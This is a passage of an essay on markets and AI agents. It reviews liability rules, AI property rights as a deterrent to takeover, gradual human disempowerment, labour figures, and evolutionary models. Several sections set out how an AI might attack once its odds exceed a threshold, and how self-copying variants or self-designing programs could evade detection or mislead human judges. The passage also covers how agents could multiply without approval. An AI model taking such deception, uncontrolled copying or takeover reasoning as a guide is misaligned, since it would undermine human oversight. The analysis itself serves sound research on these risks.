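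Regulators would also need information they don't have. Hadfield and Koh point out that an agency can test a finished car without seeing how the factory works. But to evaluate an advanced AI model, the agency may need to know how it was trained and on what data. Neither governments nor universities can afford to build their own versions for comparison. Tax inspectors can demand confidential records because the law already defines what a taxpayer owes. Governments don't yet know what rules to set for AI, so they can't be sure what information to ask for. Firms might also manipulate what they share, as banks have tended to do with financial stress tests.

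Firms may be reluctant to join. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that safety checks cost money and take time, so a safer agent may lose business to a less careful one. They propose a safety certificate that customers would pay extra for.

Whether this works depends on how many customers insist on the certificate. Suppose a firm earns $10 per job before certification, which costs $2 per job. A certified firm earns $8 per job and can serve everybody, while an uncertified firm earns $10 but only from customers who don't insist on the certificate. Joining is therefore more profitable once more than 20% of customers insist on certification. If a certified firm also loses all its other customers to cheaper or faster rivals, the threshold rises to about 56%.

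The first few customers who insist on certificates may therefore change nothing, but a few large ones could tip the market. A government could require certificates for its own purchases, and payment companies could refuse to serve unregistered agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* discusses a stronger measure, which is to make transactions with unregistered agents illegal. That would give firms a strong reason to register their agents. Some firms could still move to countries without such a law, so Tomašev and colleagues want international standards.

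### Rules in place by late 2026

The industry has made the most progress on the practical side of trade. Agents can already use common protocols to exchange messages and operate other software. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, adds a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. Visa announced a protocol the following month that helps shops distinguish approved shopping agents from other automated visitors. These systems partly answer Bryan's question of how anybody can know that an agent represents a given person. They help less with a broad instruction such as "go make $1 million", and they do not protect people outside the transaction.

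Liability law is changing more slowly. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must bring into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers must compensate people harmed by a defective product even if nobody was careless. Courts may also presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove.

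Unlike both of Hadfield and Koh's approaches, this one places responsibility on the manufacturer, who may be better able than the user to prevent the harm. But the directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data, not purely financial loss, and only individuals can claim, not companies. It could help somebody injured by a household robot, but not a company whose purchasing agent overpaid for steel, or customers who only lost money because sellers' agents kept prices high. Much of the harm that trading agents might do is therefore left to contract law, competition law and ordinary negligence claims.

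The United States has relied more on promises. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that leading technology companies had signed an accord with the White House to regulate themselves. The accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Even if the companies keep to it, it gives people who lose money to an agent no new legal claim against the agent's owner.

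Copyright holders and AI companies have begun bargaining before the law has settled who owns what. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) reports about 280 licensing deals between them by April 2026. OpenAI's deal with the publisher News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million. The paper also cites a count of 97 copyright lawsuits against AI companies in the United States. Most individual writers and musicians, unlike large publishers, cannot afford to negotiate or sue.

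Jurcys and Fenwick propose that agents negotiate access, credit and payment on behalf of individual creators. They apply Krier's bargaining argument to songs and articles, and add legal rules, technical protocols and institutional supervision to deal with collusion and other failures. The agents could greatly reduce the cost of small licences. But American courts are still deciding when AI companies may train on copyrighted work without permission. A songwriter's agent has little to sell if companies can legally use her song for free, so unsettled copyright law may be a bigger obstacle in this market than the cost of bargaining.

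### Contracts with AI systems that have their own goals

The proposals so far mostly concern agents that act for people. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, instead consider systems of roughly human ability that pursue their own long-term goals, which people do not share. They argue that, by default, people and these systems would face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do best to permanently disempower or destroy the other, whatever the other did, even though the conflict would do great harm to both.

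A simple promise of peace would be fragile because either side might abandon a burdensome promise as soon as the balance of power changed, according to *Beyond Control: The Strategic Case for AI Rights*, a forum post about the article. *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that a law against needlessly harming AI systems, like the laws that protect some animals, would do little to change this. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for certain wrongs. Both sides could then gain from repeated trade, and each would lose those gains by attacking. In a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, they note that the law already gives such rights to other powerful nonhuman entities, including corporations and states.

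The main objection is that an AI system might keep its bargains only while it was weak. Suppose it gains 3 units a year from trading with people, and would gain 10 a year if it seized everything but nothing if it tried and failed. An AI that cared only about its average gain would attack once its chance of success exceeded 30%. Making it more patient would not help, because the gains from trade and from conquest would both continue indefinitely. A petrol station that undercuts its rival faces retaliation the next day, but nobody would be left to retaliate after a successful takeover.

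The example also shows how rights might help. If trade were worth 8 a year to the AI, it would need a better than 80% chance of success before an attack was worthwhile. Contract and property rights make peace more valuable to both sides, and they might prevent a conflict while neither side was confident of winning. They would become less useful if the AI grew much stronger or could make for itself everything it used to buy from people. In the meantime, property rights would let it accumulate the resources it might need for an attack.

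Another worry is that rights would make dangerous systems harder to shut down. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares shutting them down to recalling defective cars, but accepts that a recall would not be allowed to violate the fundamental rights of systems that the law recognised as full persons. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that the law already balances one person's rights against another's, and finds no substantive legal obstacle to an off-switch for AI systems with rights. Shutting one down would take more paperwork, but the system might be more willing to cooperate if people did not treat it as something to delete at will.

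The legal part of this reply seems fairly strong. American courts have long let officials destroy spoiled food before the owner gets a hearing, and an AI system that is paused and later restarted may lose much less than the food's owner. The claim about cooperation is harder to assess because it depends on a future system's goals.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI system should own its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and the computing resources it needs to exist. Nobody could take these away, just as nobody may take a person's body to settle a debt. That might reassure the system, but it conflicts with Hadfield and Koh's corporate model, in which an agent can make credible promises because a court can seize its assets. If creditors could not seize a system's main property, it would need other assets or insurance before anybody could safely trade with it.

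*Against Coercion* offers one reason why even a very powerful AI might remain loyal to such an arrangement: the arrangement would protect AI systems from one another as well as from people. This is most plausible if many systems of similar strength distrust each other and need a neutral court. If most are copies that cooperate easily, they may be able to settle disputes without a court that people control.

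## Whose demand the market serves when machines do the work

Giving AI systems property would also affect what everyone else can buy, because sellers produce for customers who can pay. *The benevolence of the butcher* takes its title from Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest. The essay describes a market economy as serving everyone's interests, weighted roughly by how much capital each person controls. Most people control little capital, but they earn wages by selling their work, and the butcher serves them to get some of that money.

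Suppose a hundred families would together pay 5,000 a year for a field to grow their food, and a data centre operator would pay 4,000 to cover it with solar panels. The owner rents the field to the families. If automation halves the families' income and they can offer only 2,500, the owner rents it to the operator instead. Nobody has cheated, and the outcome may well be Pareto efficient. The first welfare theorem does not guarantee that everyone gets a fair share, or even enough to survive. A market of AI agents could therefore stay efficient and orderly while serving fewer and fewer people.

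### Why institutions have looked after people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this point from markets to institutions in general. Employers pay wages because they need work done. Governments need taxes, and they need enough consent that soldiers and officials carry out orders, so they have had reasons to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI becomes the more competitive choice for nearly every role, including decision-making, art and companionship, those reasons weaken. This could happen without any AI system seeking power and without a sudden leap in ability.

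The loss can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, though they may live better than before. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure what they need or affect what happens to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm.

Economic, political and cultural losses can make one another worse. Suppose a large company replaces most of its staff with AI. The former staff pay less tax and the company pays more, so the finance minister listens more to the company. The company also pays for AI-made films and articles that present automation as progress. Voters who enjoy them become less inclined to tax the company or insist that people stay in charge, and other firms find it easier to automate.

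In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the main economic reply to the paper, Tom Davidson asked why the three areas, which start out healthy, would not keep one another healthy instead. Voters could tax the company, spend the money, and remain customers whom film-makers want to please. Such feedback strengthens whichever tendency is already ahead, so the argument needs something to start the decline, and the loss of wages is the obvious candidate.

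Oil states offer a partial comparison. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI by the token (the small unit of text that models process), argues that governments living on oil have little incentive to look after their citizens. Governments living on taxes from AI capital might be similar. The paper overstates its case by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Saudi Arabia looks more like a case of relative disempowerment, since its citizens live fairly well but have little say in government. Norway was a strong democracy before it found oil and remained one. Both cases fit the paper's advice to pass such a tax early, while governments still need their citizens.

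### When automation can pay for itself

Companies need customers, but owners, governments and other companies are customers too, so the economy would not necessarily falter if it stopped serving workers. Workers' savings also help to pay for new machines. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation could do without those savings.

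Their model includes "artificial labour", meaning AI that does people's work but that owners can buy, copy and accumulate like machinery. Automation reaches what they call breakaway when

savings from capital income + savings from artificial-labour income ≥ investment needed to continue automating.

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year. Workers earn 60, and the owners of capital and artificial labour earn 40 and save 40% of it, which is 16. If further automation needs 20 a year, at least 4 must come from workers. Now suppose more automation reduces output slightly, to 98, but raises the owners' income to 55. They now save 22, which covers the 20 without any savings from workers. One of Edhan and Hellman's main results is that a shift of income towards owners can sustain automation even when the latest step lowers output.

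Breakaway doesn't necessarily make workers poor. In the model, adding artificial labour reduces total wages if it substitutes closely for people and raises them if it doesn't. But once automation can pay for itself, owners no longer depend on workers' savings. Owners in this model are people, so the economy would still serve some people. Humanity as a whole would stop being the customer only if money passed to something other than people.

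### How one per cent could become half

Suppose people hold 99% of all wealth and reinvest 70% of their returns, spending the rest. Entities run by machines hold the other 1%, pay nothing out and reinvest everything. Both earn an annual return *r*. The entities' wealth grows each year by a factor of 1 + *r* and people's by 1 + 0.7*r*, so the two shares become equal after

ln 99 / ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 + 0.7*r*)] years.

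That is about 166 years at a return of 10%, and about 28 years at 100%. A 100% return would require something like factories that double themselves every year. The time also depends heavily on how much people spend.

| Fraction of returns that people reinvest | Years to equal shares at a 10% return | Years at a 100% return |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 48 | 7 |
| **70%** | 166 | 28 |
| **95%** | 1,009 | 181 |

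The last row agrees with Christiano's view that preserving human values costs little if people save nearly as much as their competitors.

Even in the middle row, people would do very well for a long time. At a 10% return, they would be about 76,000 times richer when the shares became equal, even after spending 3% of their wealth every year. Their disempowerment would be relative, but it could become absolute if they needed something that growth cannot increase, such as land. The families who wanted the field would then be bidding against entities that held half of all wealth, and later nearly all of it.

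*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an essay by a writer known as Beren, makes a similar distinction. Beren expects people to enjoy great abundance while their share of the economy falls towards zero. Beren thinks people's long-run survival would depend on how intensely AI systems compete and how much they seek the same resources as people.

### Who would own the entities

The example works only if such entities exist and the law lets them keep what they earn. Paying no dividends is not enough, because young companies often reinvest all their profits and their shareholders still grow richer as the shares become more valuable. If people owned the machine-run entities, people would hold 100% of the wealth from the start, and their share would never fall.

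Davidson thinks human ownership of capital is the natural outcome. If AI systems earn no wages, all income is capital income, and it goes to human owners. He sees no competitive pressure for AI systems to own capital, because an owner can let software make money unsupervised and keep the proceeds. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that shareholders already have little idea what their companies are doing, yet the companies mostly serve their interests.

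Beren answers with the history of the European aristocracy. Landowners held most of the capital and dominated politics at the start of the Industrial Revolution, but became a minor force within 100 to 200 years. The fastest growth came in factories and railways, often in new firms that outsiders started small. Investors today would similarly struggle to own a stake in every promising start-up. If newcomers captured 1% of the incumbents' share in each round of growth, that share would halve in about 69 rounds. Beren thinks the actual loss per round is much larger.

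The history shows that old wealth does not secure a family's place in a new economy. But the industrialists who displaced the landowners were people, so humanity's share of wealth did not fall. Wealth can pass to machines only if they can keep it. Beren concedes that people have little direct economic incentive to build agents independent of human wishes, and expects such agents to arise from mistakes, malice or a slow drift towards autonomy. A commenter on the essay points out that if AI is reliably loyal, it is as though aristocrats who owned a given share of the capital had also commanded the same share of the industrialists and workers, all devoted to making them richer.

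Beren's argument about control seems stronger. Managers know far more about a company than investors who own small stakes in hundreds of them, and AI managers would widen the gap. Davidson makes a similar argument on the pessimists' behalf. He imagines people having to use very capable AI systems to compete, even though the systems give them only a tiny benefit and divert more than 99% of the value to their own purposes. People would still be the legal owners, but their preferences would no longer decide how most of the money was spent. Davidson finds this scenario coherent but not especially likely, and it requires AI that is badly aligned with its owners.

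The law could also create the entities deliberately. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems hold property, and *Consider granting AIs freedom* would let them own their labour. The post argues that people would lose little by this if AI is aligned, because aligned systems could donate their income to them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes AI corporations and answers the objection that they would hasten gradual disempowerment by arguing that people would keep the power to vote and regulate, and could tax the corporations to support those who lose their jobs. Such taxes might discourage work less than taxes on people do, since AI systems may not value leisure.

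In the reinvestment example, a modest 30% tax on the entities' returns would be enough to hold their share at 1% for as long as a government collected the tax, because their wealth would then grow no faster than people's.

### Living on dividends and taxes

Humans could own all the capital while most people own very little. Davidson accepts that wages could disappear and that only a small fraction of people would have a significant income from capital. He therefore expects power to concentrate in a few people's hands rather than pass to machines. He guesses that a world in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. For someone who owns nothing, there may be little difference between a world where a few people hold power and one where no humans do.

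He suggests an endowment for everyone as one remedy. The state would tax AI, give each person a sum to invest, and let people spend only the interest. This would replace wages without a new political fight every year. But it would protect people better against absolute poverty than against a falling share. If they spent all the interest, as in the first row of the table, untaxed entities that reinvested everything would catch up in 48 years instead of 166.

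Any such scheme also relies on the state to protect property or collect taxes, and Kulveit thinks people would depend on the state more heavily than they do now. Davidson asked why, since property already depends entirely on the state. Another commenter pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This seems right, because people without wages would have less to fall back on if a government broke its promises, and they could not threaten to stop working.

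Kulveit also doubts that formal ownership guarantees control. British officials have collected customs in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century. Monarchs once had much of the say over what the duties were and how to spend the revenue, but now they have little. A commenter replied that English kings lost their powers through open conflict. Charles I was executed after losing a war with Parliament, and James II was deposed. If AI systems displaced human owners in the same way, it would look more like an open takeover than a gradual one.

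Access to good investments is a more practical problem. One commenter on Davidson's post objected that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Even if such a company later sells shares to the public, ordinary savers miss the earlier growth, which went to private investors. Davidson's defenders noted that such barriers favour some people over others but give AI systems no advantage over people.

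### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios on sociological grounds. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and treat people as onlookers. Workers who lose their jobs may strike, vote for restrictions or sabotage machines, as the Luddites did with English looms in 1811 and 1812. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may organise better. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so a uniform worldwide decline is less likely.

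He adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough of them believe that AI will soon make them powerless, they may force governments to change course before it does, so predicting disempowerment could help to prevent it. He calls such a forced change of course a "social singularity".

His examples also suggest that resistance has limits. The Luddites did not stop the looms, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Hollywood's writers, who went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI, were in a better position because the studios still needed their scripts. A strike by people whose work nobody needs would achieve little, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-enhanced security forces to be able to contain a revolt. Resistance therefore seems most likely to succeed early, while employers and governments still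 depend on people. Davidson argues instead that because the process is slow, people can wait, understand it better and use AI to help them respond, but waiting is reasonable only if they act before they lose their bargaining power.

Jedlička shows that the mechanism is incomplete, because Kulveit and colleagues don't explain why the pressure to automate would overcome organised opposition everywhere. But he doesn't estimate how strong that opposition would be. He allows that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order.

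### What the labour figures show so far

If machines were already taking over people's economic role, workers should be receiving a smaller share of what the economy produces, and they are. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labour share, the percentage of output that workers receive as pay, at 53.0% for American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026. This preliminary figure is the lowest since the series began in 1947.

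But most of the decline happened before modern AI. The share was 65% in the early 1950s, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the long fall to causes such as weaker unions and factories moving abroad, and mentions AI only as a possible recent factor. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) puts the latest annual fall at 1.6%, which is about 0.9 percentage points. Revisions can be nearly half that large. The figure for the first quarter of 2026 was 54.1% in one release and 53.7% in a later one.

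In the year to the third quarter, total hours worked rose by 0.2%, real hourly pay by 1.0% and output by 2.3%. Workers' total real pay still grew, but their share of output fell, mainly because output grew faster than their pay.

Average pay could be a misleading warning sign. Edhan and Hellman treat each job as a bundle of tasks that stays with a person as long as at least one task needs a human. Near full automation, pay in the remaining human jobs can rise while total wages fall, because few of those jobs are left. A fall in hours or employment would be a better warning sign.

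National totals can also hide losses in particular occupations. In 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had declined in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had not declined similarly. The decline among young workers may be an early sign of displacement, but it concerns a small part of the workforce, and researchers cannot easily separate AI from other reasons firms hire fewer beginners.

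A lower labour share moves income from workers to owners, who for now are people. In the reinvestment example, the wealth that grows belongs to entities that have no human owner, and none of these figures measures that wealth.

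## Which agents competition multiplies

Machine-run entities without human owners could come to hold much of the world's wealth only if they lasted and multiplied. Competition will affect whether they do, and which AI agents become common more generally, because some designs get copied more than others. Which designs competition favours depends on what an agent has to do to get copied.

Suppose a shop tries two bookkeeping agents, keeps the one that saves it money and cancels the other. The maker then sells more copies of the better agent, so profit and loss have favoured the more useful product. Now suppose an agent can rent computers and start copies of itself without anyone's approval. The version that starts the most copies becomes the most common, whether or not it benefits anyone. Optimists expect customers to go on choosing agents as the shop did, while pessimists expect agents to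 spread for reasons that have little to do with usefulness, perhaps even where people still do the buying.

### Machines that make machines

Ely and Szentes (2024) ask in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* whether market prices can keep self-copying machines in check. In their model, people own all the firms and a fixed supply of electricity. Each firm runs one machine, whose output can become either consumption goods or new machines. Production uses up the machine, so some of the output must go toward replacing it. The firm chooses how much electricity to use, but the machine's software fixes how the output is divided. A machine whose software has the setting *h* makes *h* new machines first and turns the rest of its output into consumption goods. Every new machine carries a copy of the same software.

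Suppose, for illustration, that *H* machines sharing 100 units of electricity produce 400*H*/(*H* + 100) units of output.

| Machines | Total output | Output needed to replace the machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People do best with 100 machines, each of which makes one replacement and one unit of goods (*h* = 1). With 300 machines, the economy produces 50% more, but all of its output goes into replacing machines.

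Suppose a copying error creates a variant with *h* = 1.01, which makes 1.01 machines and only 0.99 units of goods. In the efficient equilibrium, a machine and a unit of goods sell for the same price, so the variant's owner earns as much as any other firm. The owner has no reason to get rid of the variant unless buyers pay less for its offspring.

If people understand the software perfectly, buyers can pay a different price for each version. Ely and Szentes show that the efficient equilibrium can then be evolutionarily stable, so a small number of slightly different newcomers cannot overturn it. This happens, for instance, if machines with *h* above 1 sell for nothing. In the example, the variant's owner would earn 0.99 but pay 1 for the machine's electricity, and would do better to leave it unplugged. Variants would still spread if buyers understood the software but paid the same price for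 every version.

If nobody can tell the versions apart, all machines sell at one price and receive the same amount of electricity. The variant then multiplies faster than normal machines. The only stable equilibrium is the one in the last row of the table, where machines make only machines and people consume nothing. The first welfare theorem does not apply because it assumes that every good has a market. People would pay for a machine that made more goods, but nobody can identify one, so such machines have no separate market.

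### Why prices miss a small deviation

Buyers in real markets understand products only partly, so Ely and Szentes let each buyer see a noisy count of how many machines the parent machine made. The count equals the true number plus a random error between −*a* and *a*, so for a normal machine it can fall anywhere from 1 − *a* to 1 + *a*. Since every machine is normal in the efficient equilibrium, buyers pay the full price for any machine whose count is in that range.

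A variant with *h* above 1 therefore risks a penalty only when its count exceeds 1 + *a*. Ely and Szentes assume the harshest penalty, which is that all the machines it made are then destroyed. If *G*(*x*) is the chance that the error is no larger than *x*, the variant's numbers multiply each period by at least

*h*·*G*(1 + *a* − *h*).

For a normal machine this equals 1. As *h* rises, the expression changes at the rate

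*G*(1 + *a* − *h*) − *h*·*g*(1 + *a* − *h*),

where *g* measures how common errors of a given size are. The first term is the gain from making extra copies and the second is the loss from detection. When *h* is barely above 1, the first term is close to 1. The second is close to zero, because Ely and Szentes assume that errors become vanishingly rare towards the edge of the range. A small enough deviation thus gains more than it loses, however accurate the count.

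If errors never exceed 0.1 and become steadily rarer as they get larger, a variant that makes a fraction *d* more machines than normal has a 50*d*² chance of being detected.

| Extra machines per period | Chance of detection | Net growth per period |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | −45% |
| 2% | 2% | −0.04% |
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | +0.095% |

Reducing the deviation from 1% to 0.1% makes the gain ten times smaller but detection a hundred times less likely, so small deviations spread while large ones die out.

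Even a small advantage eventually becomes decisive because it compounds. Ignoring the penalty, a variant that starts as one machine in a million and gains 1% per period becomes as common as the normal machine after

ln 1,000,000 / ln 1.01 ≈ 1,390 periods.

With the penalty in the table, this takes about 2,800 periods. If the count were ten times as accurate, the fastest-growing variant would gain only about 0.005% per period and need about 280,000 periods. If a period is one day, that is more than 700 years instead of under eight. The theorem applies equally to both cases because it concerns only where the economy can settle, but better monitoring would give people much more time to notice a problem and act.

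### Inspection, recall and contracts

Ely and Szentes's conclusion depends on imperfect information and on their assumption that errors become gradually less likely as they get larger. If instead all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, a variant making 1% too many machines would be detected 5% of the time and would shrink by about 4% per period. The assumption seems reasonable for most measurements, but a market could also impose a sharp limit that doesn't depend on an estimate, such as a fixed number of licences to make new machines.

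The assumption that firms cannot count their own robots is also strange if taken literally. It makes more sense if "making machines" stands for the many ways one AI system might promote its successors, such as choosing their training data or recommending them to customers. Ely and Szentes mention the use of AI to train AI as a present-day example, and that influence is harder to measure than the number of robots.

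Buyers in the model judge each machine from one reading. If they could group machines by software version, they could average the readings from many copies. The average of 10,000 independent readings would typically be wrong by about 0.0004, so a 1% deviation would be obvious. This is one reason to register agents, since a register could connect the records of many copies. People can also check whether two programs are identical without understanding either, so a factory could catch accidental copying errors by comparing files. But comparing files doesn't help with new versions, which differ from the old ones on purpose.

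Recalls could work too. If inspectors examined one machine in 100 at random each period and scrapped every variant they found, they would cancel a growth advantage of 1%. But they would need an examination that reliably recognises the variant, which people in the model lack.

The economist Tyler Cowen suggested other changes in the Marginal Revolution post *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. One is to drop the assumption of constant returns to scale, because rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. This would help if it made extra copies more expensive than ordinary replacements, but not if it raised the cost of both equally, because the variant would then keep its relative advantage.

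Cowen also points out that people in the model can respond to a variant they detect only by destroying it, and thinks richer contracts could do better. The model's machines couldn't respond to a contract, because their software fixes what they make, but the firms that sell them could. A seller that promised a refund if a machine's descendants made too many copies would have a reason to test the software before selling it. More capable AI systems might respond to rewards themselves, as Salib and Goldstein hope. Finally, Cowen suggests that variants might spread at the expense of other machines instead of people. Different kinds of machines that competed for the same inputs could limit one another's spread, although that wouldn't necessarily leave more for people.

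Two further assumptions make the ending look more certain than it is. Ely and Szentes consider only equilibria in which all machines run the same software. If a tenth of machines were variants, buyers would have reason to pay less for any machine with a suspiciously high count, which might stop the variants from spreading. People in the model also keep supplying electricity for nothing while they starve. A real population would presumably cut the supply or elect a government that did, although both would be harder if people relied on the same machines for food, as in Critch's story. The proof shows that the efficient equilibrium cannot resist every small variant and that the one without consumption can, but it does not show how an economy would get from one to the other.

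The model makes a good case against relying on prices alone. It says much less about markets with inspectors and warranties.

### Breeding agents like dogs

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made a broader evolutionary argument in 2023. It starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some kinds reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. These conditions don't require DNA, and AI systems seem to meet all of them. Developers build many different systems, customers adopt some more than others, and new systems derive from old ones.

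Hendrycks expects selection to favour agents that deceive people and seek power. For example, one company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent only not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it may earn more, and other companies may copy it. Similar pressure leads Critch's boards to give up their check-ins, but here it changes the agents themselves.

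In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this makes selfish agents likely. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs. A dog that attacks people may be put down or kept from breeding, so aggression reduces its chance of having puppies.

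Biologists usually call animals domesticated when people control their reproduction, and feral when the animals have regained that control. By this standard, AI systems are still domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop and release. Boudry and Friederich note that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself.

Domesticated agents can still be dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for killing. But in such cases the danger comes from what people want, so different customer tastes, liability rules or regulation could change the result.

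Boudry and Friederich use aviation to argue that fierce competition can make a product safer. Passengers care about safety, airlines investigate accidents thoroughly, and a company that neglects security may not survive. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and led to expensive settlements, which contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Similarly, nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its safety. Regulation also helped make both industries safer.

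The comparison with aviation works best where a defect harms the customer, as an unsafe plane harms an airline's passengers. A company whose sales agent misleads other people may profit from it, so the company has less reason to choose an honest agent unless courts or regulators make dishonesty expensive.

Customers also can select against a defect only if they recognise it. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people represented by a weaker model mostly didn't notice they were getting worse deals. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genes. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when potato plants turned poisonous, but this did not make selection blind. Their reply is fair for traits that show up in use, since people who eat poisonous potatoes fall ill, but less convincing for traits that stay hidden while they spread. People decide which of Ely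 and Szentes's machines to buy and power, so the machines are domesticated, yet harmful variants still spread because buyers can't recognise them.

An agent that understood how people were selecting it might pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich object that such an agent must already be selfish, so its deception cannot explain how selfishness evolved. A Darwinian explanation would need selfishness to build up over many generations without provoking an effective response from designers, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that. One possible reason, from Ely and Szentes's model, is that each step can be too small for buyers to notice. Whether anything like this happens in real AI development is unknown.

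### If people stop controlling the copying

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that very capable AI systems could be gravely dangerous if they escaped human supervision, copied themselves and competed for computing power and money. They disagree with him mainly about how likely this is.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels take the possibility more seriously in a 2026 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge from current trends. The abstract distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection comes from an open environment, much as one might distinguish domesticated animals from feral ones.

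Müller and his co-authors warn of a new major transition in evolution. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) notes that only seven or eight such transitions have occurred in nearly four billion years. In a statement, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that AI systems could pass on acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. Steels calls the potential speed deeply alarming. Boudry's reply in Quillette rejects the forecast in its title, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

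Planned improvements and borrowed features could make AI change much faster than living things, but Boudry and Friederich argue that they also make the process less Darwinian. If every company copies the best features of its rivals' systems, lines of descent mix and selection between them has less effect. The changes would then reflect what the designers wanted, which is reassuring only if the designers are still people or are AI systems that share people's aims.

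Müller and his co-authors recommend complete, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems. This would keep AI in the breeder scenario, but it would give whoever exercised the control a great deal of power, which is why the Foresight Institute warns against concentrating AI in one organisation. A less drastic rule might require a named owner to approve every new copy, though it would do less to stop an owner who profited from reckless copying.

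Markets could also produce cases between the two scenarios. An agent might rent its own computers for $10 a day, earn $12 by translating documents, and spend the surplus on starting copies. It would make these copies without anyone's approval, but customers would still influence how many there were, because an agent that translated badly couldn't pay its rent. If the agent instead earned the $12 through fraud, or avoided rent by running on stolen computing power, it could multiply without being useful to anyone. Profit and loss are therefore still of some value when agents copy themselves, provided that property is secure and someone punishes fraud. Losing control over copying would make enforcement more important and probably harder.

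### When AI systems design their successors

Boudry and Friederich doubt that selection would become blind even if AI systems took over their own design, because such systems would plan their improvements. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, shows that selection could still matter. In his model, each program designs its own successors, which may differ greatly from it. People can't control the designs, but they decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants. Harris calls this amount the program's fitness.

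A program's long-run success depends on how fast its descendants multiply, not just on its own fitness. Suppose one program doubles its numbers once, but its descendants only replace themselves. Another designs descendants that multiply by 1.1 in every generation. The second line overtakes the first in the eighth generation and keeps growing. Harris measures this long-run growth with a "lineage exponent", the average factor by which a program's line multiplies per generation.

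Fitness can fall towards zero if programs design steadily worse successors and nothing preserves the earlier versions. Harris proves that fitness will approach the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of leaving a "locked" copy, which only copies itself. Locked copies preserve each improvement, and the fittest ones gradually crowd out the rest.

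But fitness may not match what people need. Suppose human judges allocate the computing power, and a program can earn up to 10 points for real ability and up to 3 for misleading the judges. Only a program with full marks for both can reach the maximum of 13. Harris proves that under the same two conditions the population approaches this maximum, provided that the points are added together and that ability and deception evolve independently. The programs do not need to start out selfish, because designs that happen to mislead the judges receive more computing power and leave more descendants.

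Competition favours deceptive programs only when deception raises their average score. Suppose a program gains 3 points for misleading a judge but loses 20 if the judge notices. Trying to mislead then raises its average score only if judges notice less than about 13% of the time. If they notice more often, programs that don't try score highest. Relying on human judges is therefore dangerous mainly when deception is hard to detect or the penalty is small, and either could become more likely as programs grow more capable than their judges.

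Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. Programs would then gain nothing by misleading a human judge, although they might still exploit flaws in the test. The tests would also leave out anything people care about but can't measure automatically. They might work well for checking whether code runs correctly, but probably not for judging whether advice is kind or wise.

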